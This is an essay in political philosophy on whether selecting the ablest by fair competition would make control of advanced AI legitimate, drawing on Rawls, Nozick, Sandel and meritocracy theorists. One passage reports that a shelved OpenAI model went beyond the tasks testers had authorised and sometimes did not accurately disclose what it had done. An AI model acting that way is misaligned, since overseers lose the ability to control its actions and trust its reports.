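# Undeserved Talent and Rule by the Ablest: Would Fair Competition Justify Control of Advanced AI?

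## Fair opportunity and the positions that control advanced AI

Fair equality of opportunity is a principle of justice that the American philosopher John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It requires that people with equal talent, and equal willingness to use it, have equal prospects of reaching the desirable positions in their society, whatever class they were born into. It is closely related to meritocracy, a system that distributes positions, rewards or political power according to merit, meaning the qualities that make a person good at a given role. Most writing on these ideas concerns university places and well-paid jobs. A few posts in AI companies raise the same issues, but the good being distributed is control over the most capable AI systems. The people in these posts decide how to train the systems, who may use them and for what, and their decisions affect people who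 had no part in them.

If a society filled the positions that control advanced AI through a faultless competition, would the winners still form an illegitimate caste? A caste is a group ranked above others across many areas of life and closed to outsiders, usually by birth. Legitimacy is the moral standing to make decisions that bind others, which differs from being good at making them. A stranger who seized a family's savings and invested them brilliantly would have the skill but not the standing. Fair equality of opportunity may also be the wrong standard for these positions, even if the winners never became a caste. Political theorists have begun to ask such questions about AI more generally. *AI and Political Theory* (2026), a chapter not yet peer reviewed, surveys work on what existing theories imply for AI and which of their assumptions may need rethinking.

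### Rawls's two principles

Rawls argues for his principles with a thought experiment called the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes free and equal people who must agree on the basic terms of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about psychology, economics and politics, but not their own class, race, sex, talents, religion or plan of life, so none of them can hold out for rules that favour the rich or the gifted. The encyclopedia contrasts this with John Locke's social contract, whose parties know all of this about themselves. Locke supposed that most of them, including women and poor men, could rationally accept a constitution that reserved political rights for men of property, a bargain that the veil would prevent. Rawls's agreement is hypothetical and not binding; he offers it as a way to work out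 what people's existing convictions about justice commit them to.

He thinks the parties would choose two principles. Gilabert (2015), in *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, collects the wordings from Rawls's successive books, which come to this:

1. Each person has the same claim to a full set of equal basic liberties, among them freedom of speech and conscience, protection from arbitrary arrest, and the right to vote and hold public office.
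2. Social and economic inequalities must attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The second of these conditions is the difference principle.

The first principle outranks the second, and within the second, fair opportunity outranks the difference principle. So a government may not restrict free speech to make people richer, at least under what Rawls calls reasonably favourable conditions. The first principle also gives political rights a special guarantee, which Rawls calls their fair value. Among citizens "similarly gifted and motivated", the chance to hold office and influence policy must not depend on wealth or class.

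Authority over other people is one of the goods that Rawls's theory distributes. His list of "primary goods", the all-purpose means that citizens need whatever their aims, includes the "powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of authority and responsibility". Commentators do not quite agree on which rule governs these powers. Gilabert puts them under fair equality of opportunity and leaves income and wealth to the difference principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists powers and prerogatives with income and wealth, among the inequalities that must benefit the least advantaged. If Gilabert's division is taken strictly, a very powerful post satisfies Rawls's second principle once everyone has had a fair chance at it. The encyclopedia's reading also requires someone to show that the worst off gain from the post having so much power.

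It is also unclear which principle applies to control of AI. Gilabert explains that the first principle applies mainly to the constitution and the second mainly to the economy and civil society. A senior post in an AI company looks like a position in the economy, but that classification is open to doubt if the holder's decisions bind the public much as laws do.

### Formal and fair equality of opportunity

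Formal equality of opportunity requires that positions be open to all applicants and go to the best qualified. It rules out hiring a nephew over a better applicant, or rejecting applicants for their race, sex or religion. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* calls the second requirement "meritocratic" equality of opportunity. An older edition of the entry, with the same title, more simply uses "formal equality of opportunity" for both requirements.

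The formal rule allows almost any kind of position. The older edition describes a hypothetical autocracy in which one person runs the whole economy by command. If anyone may apply to be autocrat, and the post goes to the applicant fittest for autocratic rule, that society satisfies formal equality of opportunity for that post.

In 1962 the philosopher Bernard Williams published the standard example of a society where opportunity is formally equal but not fair. A warrior class enjoys great prestige and has always recruited from the rich. Reformers open it to everyone and select by physical strength. The rich still take every place because everyone else is too badly fed to grow strong. Opportunity is formally equal, since the examiners discriminate against nobody and the strongest candidates win. But it isn't fair, because a poor child born with the same potential as a rich one has no real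 prospect of becoming a warrior.

Fair equality of opportunity condemns this, because the two children's prospects differ by class alone. Better food for the poor would not satisfy it. The current edition continues the story. The schools of the rich teach sword skills, and reformers bring the same lessons to every school. Rich families then hire private tutors, and the gap opens again. The principle requires a society to keep closing such gaps as long as they come from class, but not to close the gap between a gifted child and an ungifted one. Stanford University's *Fair Equality of Opportunity*, a short guide to the principle, counts fewer native abilities among the obstacles that the principle allows people to face. It allows this even though Rawls holds that native talent is as morally arbitrary as class, meaning that neither in itself gives anyone a moral claim to greater reward.

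Scholars disagree about how much Rawls meant to demand. Samuel Freeman, a leading interpreter, denies that Rawls wanted people with equal natural talent to have equal chances. He reads the principle as requiring that everyone, and especially the disadvantaged, have opportunities to develop their talents. The stronger reading, which does require equal chances for the equally talented, is more useful for testing control of AI, because an objection to the winners that holds when chances are fully equal also holds when they are less equal.

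Both rules, formal and fair, concern how people come to fill positions. An open competition for the best qualified, as the current edition puts it, "does not itself tell us which positions should exist", nor what should count as being qualified, nor what rewards a post should carry. Its example is a factory with four workstations that call for different skills, such as heavy lifting at one and manual dexterity at another. The managers may keep each worker at one station or rotate everybody through all four. Both arrangements are compatible with open hiring on qualifications, but the best qualified would be specialists under the first and versatile people under the second. Likewise, applying fair equality of opportunity can show whether twelve people came fairly by twelve posts controlling advanced AI, but not whether there should be twelve such posts, or two, or two thousand, or how much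 each holder should be free to decide.

### What control of advanced AI consists of

A controlling position is one whose holder can decide how a company trains a leading AI system, whether and when to release it, who has access to it, and what they may use it for. There were examples of each kind of decision in 2026.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after AI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. It planned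 to release Astra soon, but to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and widen access for defensive use later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same restriction.

These decisions may all have been sound, but what matters here is that OpenAI made them. It wrote the framework that defines "Critical", concluded that Astra met the definition, and judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. Its announcement doesn't mention needing any outside body's consent for these steps.

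Four weeks later the company shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks that testers had authorised, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that on safety and alignment "there's a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Somebody had to weigh that trade-off, and OpenAI set the bar itself. Nearly two months after shelving the model, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

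The US military and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, quarreled publicly over how the military could use them. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, issued a memorandum requiring all of the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Anthropic accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. But it refused to drop its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so a company was deciding which lawful uses of its system a government could buy.

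The same dispute shows that this discretion has limits. Ford (2026) reports in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* that military officials threatened to compel the company under Cold War-era legislation. On 27 February Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company replied in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). Export controls gave the government further leverage. Anthropic restored access to its restricted model Claude Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations after the government approved it, according to the release notes in *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

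The companies describe all of these as company decisions and do not name the officers who made them. The evidence therefore shows that the firms have discretion, but it is less clear how much any one person has. A post counts as a controlling position only to the extent that its holder has a real share of that discretion.

### The fair contest

One imagined case allows both questions to be put without the accidents of particular firms. Call it the fair contest. Its conditions are these:

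1. Twelve seats carry control of the most capable AI system. Their holders decide how to train it, when to release it, who has access and what anyone may use it for.
2. Every child has had equal schooling and equal care.
3. Anyone may compete, and the selectors show no bias.
4. The twelve ablest candidates win.
5. No outside body can remove the winners or overrule their decisions.

The second condition is far more demanding than it sounds. The current edition of *Equality of Opportunity* points out that poor nutrition in pregnancy may affect the talents with which a child is born. Equal care therefore has to begin before birth. Parents who push their children harder than others do would also make opportunities unequal, unless society gave an equivalent push to every other child of the same talent. The older edition notes that any scheme to achieve this would apparently involve extensive meddling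 in family life, which many people would find nightmarish. For the fair contest, we set that objection aside and suppose the condition is met. We also make the large assumption that the selectors know what the ability to control AI consists of and can measure it without error.

By design, the contest satisfies both formal and fair equality of opportunity, but its description doesn't guarantee that it satisfies the difference principle or the principle of equal basic liberties. The fifth condition differs most from the events of 2026, when a government pressured a company that refused it.

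The contest is idealized so heavily because most complaints about the people who run powerful institutions concern how they got there. A founder appoints a friend, rich parents buy the schooling that wins the interview, or a panel passes over the women. Such complaints may well be true of actual AI companies, but the natural reply to them is to hold a better competition. The fair contest already excludes nepotism, advantages from inherited wealth and discrimination, so anyone who still objects to the twelve must be objecting to rule by the ablest itself. If that objection succeeds, it also applies to real companies, because winning a flawed contest cannot make power legitimate if winning a flawless one does not. A successful defense of the twelve would not carry over, since the people who now hold such posts did not win them under these conditions.

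"Rule by the ablest" still combines two things a person might object to, using ability to decide who rules and giving anyone power that no one else can check. We can separate them by changing the fifth condition so that an elected legislature can dismiss any of the twelve and reverse their decisions, while the rest of the case stays the same. If this change removes a person's objection, they were objecting to the unchecked power, not to choosing the twelve by ability.

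## Rawls's argument that natural talents are undeserved

Rawls argues that people are born with their natural talents and did nothing to earn them, so being talented does not by itself entitle a person to more than others get. This gives a reason to doubt any claim by the twelve winners of the fair contest that they deserve their seats, even though they were the ablest candidates and did not owe their success to rich parents or better schools.

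### The steps of the argument

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, makes this argument in sections 12, 17 and 48 of the book without ever setting it out formally. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Nobody deserves their natural talents, any more than they deserve the class they were born into.
2. People have to work to develop their talents, but the character that makes them willing to work depends in good part on fortunate family and social circumstances, for which they can claim no credit.
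3. A trait that someone has by good fortune does not in itself give that person a moral claim to rules that reward the trait.
4. Therefore neither talent nor the character behind effort gives anyone a claim to greater rewards before there are rules that attach rewards to them.

Few people dispute the first premise. Rawls later called it "a truism", in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Rawls against desert* (2004), Chris Bertram's blog post defending Rawls's argument. The premise about effort is more cautious. Rawls calls it "problematic" to say that people deserve the character that lets them make an effort, but he doesn't say that they never deserve it.

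Rawls does not state the third premise, though the conclusion doesn't follow without it. He needs only a conclusion about what the rules of a society should be, so it is enough for him that one person's luck at birth is no reason to write the rules in that person's favour. A more sweeping premise, that people can deserve something only if they deserve everything that helped to bring it about, would be plainly false. It would imply that a strong swimmer who pulled a child from a river deserved no thanks, because she did nothing to deserve her lungs. Bertram insists on the narrower reading. He takes Rawls's remark that nobody deserves their talents to be about choosing a scheme of cooperation for a whole society, not about who ought to get more within it. The political theorist Jacob Levy answered in the comments that many good readers had found a broader denial of desert in the book, but then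 granted that he might have been misreading it.

In section 48, Rawls reaches a similar conclusion without relying on luck at birth. In a competitive market, people's pay reflects what their work adds to output, which depends on how many others offer the same skill and how many customers want it. A singer whose voice deteriorates earns less, but nobody thinks she has become less deserving. Rawls also holds that principles of justice cannot be based on moral worth, because he defines moral worth by those principles. On his definition, a person of moral worth has a sense of justice, and we have to know what justice requires before we can identify such people. He compares a society that made rewarding desert its first principle to one that created property to punish thieves.

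Under just rules, people can still become entitled to the rewards offered for certain work by doing that work. Rawls calls this a legitimate expectation. A surgeon can insist on the salary in her contract, but the contract doesn't show that surgeons ought to be paid that much. *Legitimate expectations* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, describes his rejection of prior desert as one of the most radical features of his theory, because justice has so widely been thought to mean giving everyone what they morally deserve.

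### The four systems

In section 12 Rawls compares four ways of organizing a society. All of them protect the basic liberties and have a roughly free market, but they differ in what they do about two causes of inequality, the class people are born into and the talents they are born with.

| System | Who can reach the positions | Limit on what winners gain | Causes of inequality it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
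| Natural liberty | Formal equality of opportunity | None beyond efficiency | Neither |
| Liberal equality | Fair equality of opportunity | None beyond efficiency | Class |
| Natural aristocracy | Formal equality of opportunity | Difference principle | Talent |
| Democratic equality | Fair equality of opportunity | Difference principle | Class and talent |

Under natural liberty, anyone may legally apply for any position, and the market determines who gets what. The outcome may be efficient, in the economist's sense that no change could benefit one person without harming another. But serfdom can also be efficient in this sense, if reforming it would harm landowners, so efficiency is not enough for justice. Rawls mainly objects that talent, class and accident have shaped the present distribution of wealth over time, and that natural liberty lets them determine what people get.

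Liberal equality adds fair equality of opportunity, which requires society to prevent excessive accumulations of wealth and design its schools to even out class barriers. Rawls objects that even if this worked perfectly, income and wealth would still depend on natural talent, and he sees no more reason to permit that than to let them depend on class. He also thinks it cannot work perfectly while families exist, because families affect how far children develop their abilities and how hard they are willing to try.

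Gomberg (2010), in *Dilemmas of Rawlsian Opportunity*, argues that this second problem persists in Rawls's own preferred system. Fair equality of opportunity covers only people who are equally willing to use their talents, and on Gomberg's reading Rawls believed class affects this willingness. The principle then allows a child from a less advantaged class to have worse prospects than an equally gifted child from a richer one. Rawls accepts the inequality if it improves the prospects of those who have least.

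A natural aristocracy keeps positions legally open but does nothing more to reduce the effects of class. It lets gifted people have more only where this helps the poorer parts of society. Rawls connects it with noblesse oblige, the idea that people of high rank owe service to those below them. Democratic equality, the system he favours, combines fair opportunity with the difference principle.

Rawls calls liberal equality and natural aristocracy "unstable". He means that a person's reasons for adopting either view are also reasons to move beyond it, not that such societies would collapse. Someone who objects to natural liberty because class is a matter of luck should notice that talent is too, and so has no reason to stop at liberal equality. Someone who starts by worrying about talent should likewise come to worry about class.

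The comparison of class with talent can also be used to defend natural liberty. Pomona College's *Rawls on Libertarianism*, a set of lecture notes, quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who asked whether inheriting a rare voice gives any better ethical title to high returns than inheriting property does. According to the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon in *Equality of Opportunity: A Normative Anatomy*, a revised version of his 2013 Oxford lecture, Friedrich Hayek saw no more reason to object to differences in children's prospects that come from family wealth than to those that come from genes, and he objected to neither. So the comparison shows that the two kinds of luck should be treated alike, but not that either calls for correction. Rawls acknowledges that his own remarks are not strictly an argument for democratic equality, since the proper argument depends on what people would agree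 to in the original position.

The notes from Pomona College raise a different difficulty, that Rawls's reasoning seems to favour natural aristocracy over democratic equality. Suppose two people end up in the lowest class, one because she was born with little talent and the other because no school ever developed his. If both kinds of luck are equally arbitrary, neither person has the greater complaint, and the sensible response is to make life at the bottom as good as possible for both. The difference principle already does this. But fair equality of opportunity, which Rawls ranks above it, can interfere, because society must keep paying for equal chances even when the money would do more good elsewhere. In the notes' example, society must choose between improving the lives of intellectually disabled people and making sure that everyone can afford the best college that will take them, and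 it's hard to see why the college places should always come first.

Rawls answers, in a passage that Scanlon quotes, that people shut out of desirable positions lose not only pay and privilege but also "the realization of self" that comes from exercising skill in a social role. He counts this among the main forms of human good, and money would not replace it. This answer does not rest on the arbitrariness of talent. It gives fair opportunity a value of its own, though perhaps not enough to justify an absolute priority over the needs of the least talented. Anyone defending fair opportunity for controlling positions will therefore need some argument other than that class is arbitrary.

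### Rawls's warning about meritocracy

Section 17 takes up the objection that fair opportunity leads to a meritocratic society, which Rawls called "callous" in 1971. Such a society uses equal opportunity to release people's energies in the pursuit of "economic prosperity and political dominion". Its upper and lower classes differ sharply in their means of life and in their authority within organizations. The poorer classes have an impoverished culture, while a technocratic elite serves the national pursuit of power and wealth. Equal opportunity here means an equal chance "to leave the less fortunate behind".

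Rawls thinks that this danger threatens liberal equality and natural aristocracy but not democratic equality. Under the difference principle, gifted people may not gain merely because they are gifted. A society that follows this principle would pay for education partly because it enriches people's lives, including those of people who will never be very productive. Justice also limits hierarchy, because the least favoured need a secure sense of their own worth.

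This defence works better for income than for authority. Rawls generally identifies the least advantaged by their income and wealth, on the assumption that people with more authority tend to be better off in other respects. But someone who controls an AI system might earn a modest salary and still decide what millions of people may do with it. If the twelve winners made everyone richer, the incomes of the worst off would rise while the gap in authority stayed the same. Rawls could still object to that gap because of its effect on self-respect, but he doesn't say in section 17 how large a gap would be too large.

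### Two readings of "morally arbitrary"

How much the argument proves depends on what Rawls means when he calls talent "arbitrary from a moral point of view". On the strong reading, it is unjust for people's advantages to track arbitrary traits. On the weak reading, such traits do not by themselves justify special rewards, but an advantage that tracks them can be just if something else justifies it.

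The strong reading is easy to find in discussions of Rawls. The political philosopher Michael Sandel gives it in *John Rawls*, a chapter for students, where the main idea is that income and opportunity should not depend on morally arbitrary factors. Rawls's own wording can suggest this reading. He says the most obvious injustice of natural liberty is that it lets these factors influence people's shares "improperly", though that word leaves open whether they could influence shares properly.

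G. A. Cohen, an egalitarian critic of Rawls, pointed out that if it were unjust for advantages to track talent, as the strong reading holds, Rawls's own difference principle would permit injustice, because it allows talented people to have more. Scanlon concludes that Rawls must have meant the weak reading.

A small example with invented figures shows how the difference principle fits it. Suppose a society has one gifted and one ungifted worker, and can choose among three sets of rules:

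| Rules | Gifted worker gets | Ungifted worker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate incentives | 16 | 12 |
| Unrestricted market | 25 | 11 |

Under the difference principle, moderate incentives are the right choice because 12 is the most that the worse-off person can have. The gifted worker ends up with 4 more than the other, and this advantage corresponds to the difference in talent. On the strong reading this is unjust, and only equal pay would avoid the injustice, though it would leave both workers with less. On the weak reading the gifted worker's talent does not justify the extra 4, but the ungifted worker's gain from 10 to 12 does. The same reasoning rules out the unrestricted market, which would give the gifted worker 9 more than moderate incentives do but the other worker 1 less, a loss that talent alone can't justify.

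Cohen rejected the weak reading, arguing that Rawls needs the strong one to explain why equal shares are the starting point and any departure from them must be justified. Scanlon replies that this starting point has a different basis, and Rawls's theory does seem able to supply one. People behind the veil of ignorance don't know whether they are gifted, so none of them has a reason to accept less than an equal share until they learn what they would gain by it.

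Cohen raises another challenge, which the weak reading does not answer. The ungifted worker gets 12 only because the gifted worker won't produce as much without the extra pay. If the gifted worker could produce as much for less but refuses to, Cohen doubts that the inequality is necessary. His challenge concerns what talented people may demand for their work, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on what "arbitrary" means.

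The weak reading fits section 17 better, where Rawls says that the natural distribution of talents is "neither just nor unjust", and that the fact that nobody deserves their talents is no reason to ignore differences in talent, let alone eliminate them. But Scanlon admits in a footnote that this reading leaves Rawls's case against natural liberty unfinished. Rawls would still have to show that efficiency is not a good enough justification to offer people who would have more under a more equal system.

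### Nozick on entitlement without desert

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick replied to Rawls in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people can be entitled to things they do not deserve. Nobody did anything to deserve two healthy kidneys, but others may not take one away. If people are entitled to their talents in the same way, Nozick argues, they are also entitled to whatever they legitimately gain from them. In his best-known example, a million fans each pay twenty-five cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. The money was theirs to spend, so Nozick sees no injustice in Chamberlain keeping it, whether or not he deserves his talent.

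Rawls accepts some of this. He says that talented people have a right to their natural assets, under the basic liberty that protects the integrity of the person, and that they are entitled to whatever they acquire under the rules of a fair system. The Pomona College lecturer suggests that Nozick would add that a lack of talent is not an unfairness, because only people can treat anyone unfairly. Rawls could agree with this too, since he applies the words "just" and "unjust" only to what institutions do with natural differences.

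Rawls and Nozick disagree about where the rules of property and taxation come from. Nozick thinks that people's rights over themselves and their property already settle what they may keep. Rawls thinks that a society has to design these rules, and a right to one's own body does not determine a tax rate. A reader who begins with strong natural property rights will side with Nozick, and the argument from undeserved talent gives that reader little reason to reconsider.

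Even if Nozick is right about income, his argument does little for the winners of the fair contest. Chamberlain's fans gave him money that belonged to them. The winners receive authority over who may use an AI system and for what, and most of the people affected never gave anything in an exchange. The founder of an AI company might use Nozick's argument to defend her ownership of what she built. But the twelve got their seats from selectors and can't trace those seats to anything they already owned.

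### The claim that people deserve credit for effort

Most people put more weight on effort than on talent when judging what people deserve. If one of two equally gifted pianists practises for ten years and the other doesn't practise, it seems natural to say that the first deserves the better career. Rawls replies that willingness to practise depends on family circumstances and on talent, since the better endowed are more likely to strive. He sees no way to discount for this good fortune, and concludes that rewarding desert is impracticable.

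That conclusion is limited, because some of a person's effort may be their own doing even if nobody can measure how much. Bertram offers a better defence of Rawls. Citizens who reasonably disagree about what makes a life worthwhile will also disagree about who is deserving, so they have no public standard to apply. Even if they had one, no economy could be made to reward people according to it, and a free market certainly does not. Bertram asks whether the investor Warren Buffett is more morally deserving than the firefighters of 11 September 2001, and expects everyone, including Buffett, to say no.

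If a fortunate childhood reduces the credit that people can take for hard work, as Rawls's remarks about character imply, an unfortunate one should also reduce the blame that criminals bear. Yet Rawls says that the people whom a reasonably just society punishes have normally done something wrong. He defends the difference by arguing that the two institutions have different purposes. Criminal law upholds duties not to injure others, while unequal pay exists to cover the costs of training and to attract people to the work where society most needs them. This explains why punishment and pay follow different rules, but not why luck should reduce credit without reducing blame. Rawls could concede that people deserve some credit for effort and still argue that unequal pay does not exist to reward it.

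The concession would not help the winners of the fair contest much either. The selectors chose the twelve ablest candidates, who may not have been the twelve hardest workers. If effort created a claim to a seat, a less gifted candidate who worked harder and came thirteenth might have a better claim than some of the winners.

### Sandel on talents as a common asset

Even if Rawls is right that gifted people have no prior claim to greater rewards, it doesn't follow that everyone else has a claim on what their gifts produce. Sandel made this objection in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), in response to Rawls's description of the difference principle as an agreement to regard the distribution of talents as a "common asset". If a gifted engineer doesn't deserve her gift, Sandel argues, it may be hers by accident, or it may belong to nobody. Rawls needs a further reason for saying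 that society has a claim to the benefits.

Sandel thinks that only a community whose members see belonging to it as part of who they are could supply that reason. In such a community, using one member's gifts to benefit the others would not be using her for the benefit of strangers. But Rawls describes people as separate individuals with their own aims, whose identity does not depend on such ties. Sandel therefore concludes that Rawls relies on a kind of community that his theory does not allow for.

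Section 17 provides some evidence for this. Rawls says the difference principle expresses the ideal of fraternity, and he compares it to the way members of a family commonly do not wish to gain unless the others gain too. Even so, he has two replies to Sandel. The common asset is the distribution of talents, meaning the variety of abilities across a population, and individuals keep the right to their own abilities. In the revised edition, Rawls says that people share the greater benefits that come from "the complementarities of this distribution". For example, a surgeon can specialize only because other people grow food and build hospitals, so what she earns from her own skill depends on theirs.

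Rawls also doesn't need any idea of collective ownership. Everyone's well-being depends on a scheme of cooperation, so those who do worst under it may ask for terms they could reasonably accept, and they can ask this even of strangers. Sandel could still say that people won't keep honouring such terms unless they feel some attachment to each other, and he may be right. That would cast doubt on whether Rawls's society could last, but it would not show that gifted people had a claim to more.

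### What the winners can claim

The fair contest is close to liberal equality applied to power, because it eliminates the influence of class and lets ability decide who gets the seats. If Rawls's argument is sound, neither the winners' talents nor the upbringing they shared with everyone else entitles them to claim the seats as a reward they deserved before any rules existed. To avoid this conclusion, they would need a positive theory on which merit itself grounds desert.

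In one sense the twelve did deserve to win. People sometimes say after a match that the losing side deserved to win, meaning that it showed more of the skill the game calls for. By that standard all twelve deserved their victory, because the selectors made no mistakes. Rawls calls this a nonmoral sense of the word, and someone who thinks no such seats should exist could still agree that the winners deserved them in this sense.

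The winners may also have a legitimate expectation. They won under published rules, so each has a better claim to a seat than the candidate who came thirteenth. But such expectations are legitimate only if the arrangement that created them is just, so the winners can't use theirs to prove that it is. People who never entered the contest but must live with the decisions of the twelve can accept that the best candidates won and still ask why anyone should have so much authority. Early in the book, Rawls says that inequalities of authority, like those of wealth, must benefit the least advantaged, and winning the contest doesn't show that the seats do so.

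None of this shows that it was wrong to select the twelve for their ability. Scanlon, as part of a larger test for justifying inequalities, explains why such selection doesn't depend on desert. A hospital hires the most skilful surgeon because its patients will do better, whether or not she deserves her steady hands. This reason disappears when a position takes no special skill. Scanlon imagines a group that needs someone to direct the others only so that they all act together, a job anybody could do. Choosing people for some personal characteristic would then be objectionable discrimination, and fairness might require a lottery.

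The strong reading of "arbitrary" would count equally against selection by ability and selection by lot. A lottery winner has done nothing to deserve the winning ticket, so filling the twelve seats by lot would also give some people an advantage for a morally arbitrary reason. If such advantages are unjust, the objection is to having twelve superior seats at all, however society fills them. On the weak reading, which fits Rawls's text better, the fact that ability depends on luck does not make it wrong to choose the ablest, provided that the seats themselves are justified and that ability leads their holders to use them well.

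## What merit is, and what would count as merit for controlling AI

The winners of the fair contest could still claim to deserve their positions if merit itself gives people a moral claim to them. A few philosophers defend this view, though Rawls's argument that talents are undeserved makes it harder to believe. To judge their case, we have to distinguish merit from desert, qualification and good results, which people treat as the same thing in everyday speech.

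### Merit, desert, qualification and results

Merit depends on what people are sharing out. Aristotle argues that the best flute should go to the best flute player, and that coming from a better family gives a player no claim to it, because birth adds nothing to the playing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) uses the example of Albert Einstein, who would not count as having merit in a conversation about great baseball players.

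Merit also differs from good results. In the encyclopedia's example, Daryl and John apply for a job at a widget factory. Daryl is more skilled, faster, more careful and more collegial. But the factory is full of racists who dislike Daryl's race, so he would make fewer widgets per hour than John. Daryl still has more merit. A utilitarian might recommend hiring John, but would have no reason to call him the better applicant. Results can also be misleading evidence of merit, since a physicist without the ability to do prize-winning research could win a Nobel Prize by stealing someone else's.

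Discussing a similar case in 1985, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that black skin would count as merit if it helped a doctor do a particular medical job better. He later withdrew this and compared skin colour to height, which helps a basketball player contribute to a team but isn't a virtue. His later view allows a distinction between merit and qualification. Anything that helps a person serve the purposes of a post can be a qualification, including height or a security clearance, while merit covers only skills and virtues.

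Desert is a moral claim that does not depend on the rules in force. Suppose the organizers of a race give all blonde runners a ten-second head start, and a blonde narrowly beats a brunette. The rules entitle the blonde to the medal, but the brunette ran faster and deserves it. Philosophers disagree about how desert relates to merit. Louis Pojman treated desert as a kind of merit, while Owen McLeod treats merit as a kind of desert. The most useful proposal for the twelve winners is that merit is the basis on which people deserve things, because the twelve certainly have merit.

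### Mulligan's theory

Thomas Mulligan, a philosopher at Georgetown University who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, has worked out this proposal most fully. Mulligan (2018), in *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, argues that economic justice consists entirely in giving people what they deserve. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. People ought to get what they deserve.
2. They can deserve jobs and incomes only if they had equal opportunity.
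3. Therefore society ought to establish equal opportunity.
4. Once it has, the applicant with the most merit deserves the job, and each person deserves an income in proportion to what they contribute to the economy.

The second premise comes from thinking about races. The fastest runner normally deserves the medal, but deserves it less, or not at all, if someone hobbled the other runners before the start. So Mulligan wants every child to have roughly equal health care, education and social support, and he would forbid nepotism in private companies as well as public ones.

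On income, Mulligan follows Aristotle's idea of proportional equality, under which people's shares should be proportional to their merit. He gave The Inequality Podcast the example of a community garden. Anne contributes twice as much as Beth to what the garden produces, so she deserves twice as much of the produce. He does not think present incomes follow this pattern. Stan O'Neal left the investment bank Merrill Lynch with $162 million after the bank posted a quarterly loss of $2 billion, and Mulligan complains that Rawls would have to approve if enriching such bankers happened to help the worst off.

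The main support for Mulligan's theory is its intuitive appeal, and he does not defend it by its results. When asked about a case like the widget factory, he said the firm should hire the most qualified person even if its racist employees then produce less. Hiring on merit does tend to make an economy efficient and to reduce resentment among those who lose, but these benefits are side effects. As evidence of the theory's appeal, Mulligan cites studies in experimental economics and social psychology which suggest that people in many cultures want rewards to follow merit. Such studies can count against a theory of justice that almost nobody could accept, but they don't prove that what most people believe is true.

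Mulligan also has to answer Rawls, and part of his answer draws on the essentiality of origin, the thesis associated with the philosopher Saul Kripke that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg. If the thesis is true, nobody existed beforehand who might have received other genes, so it is odd to call a gifted person the winner of a lottery. But she still did nothing to earn her gifts, and Rawls's argument requires only that. The case of the strong swimmer gives Mulligan a better defence, because she deserved thanks for the rescue even though she had done nothing to earn her strong lungs.

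### Miller's narrower theory

The British political theorist David Miller also defends desert, but only as one principle of justice among several. In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), he argues that the right principle depends on how people are related to one another. In families and close communities, goods should go to those who need them. Where people cooperate for mutual advantage, as in firms and markets, each should get what their contribution deserves. Citizens of the same state should have equal rights and standing. One of the book's chapters is titled "Two Cheers for Meritocracy".

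For Miller, the best-qualified applicant has a claim to a job largely because the job carries rewards, and those rewards will match contributions only if jobs go to the people who can contribute most. This explains why it's unfair to pass over an able accountant, but it assumes that the job is part of the economy. If the person in a position to control advanced AI makes decisions that bind the public much as laws do, Miller's scheme gives a reason to treat that position as a matter of citizenship, where merit does not determine people's shares.

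### Whether anyone can deserve authority

Desert requires a suitable match between what people have done and what they get, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle of fitness. For example, prison is a fitting response to a crime, but a medal is not. Anne's double share of the vegetables fits her work because she helped grow them. Suppose she asks instead for the right to decide what Beth may plant and whether Beth may enter the garden. Anne's digging did not produce Beth's freedom to decide these things, so Anne cannot claim any of that freedom as a reward for her work.

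Mulligan could reply that many ordinary jobs include authority. If the ablest surgeon deserves to be head of surgery, she presumably deserves the authority that comes with it, because nobody can run an operating theatre without giving instructions. That seems right, but her authority covers a limited range of tasks, her staff can resign, and the hospital can dismiss her. At most she deserves the job as the hospital has designed it. Her skill does not show that the job should include power over people who never joined the hospital.

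When people's abilities fade, they keep some of the things they earned and lose others. A runner keeps her Olympic medal after her knees give out, since she deserved it for a race she has already run. An airline stops a pilot from flying when his eyesight fails, even after thirty faultless years, and does him no wrong if it honours his pension. Authority over others is more like the pilot's job than the runner's medal. We give it to people mainly because of how we expect them to use it, while Mulligan himself holds that desert is never forward-looking. When people say that a captain has earned her command, they are partly honouring her record and partly treating it as evidence that she will command well. She might deserve the honour, but her crew have a reason to obey her in future only because of that evidence.

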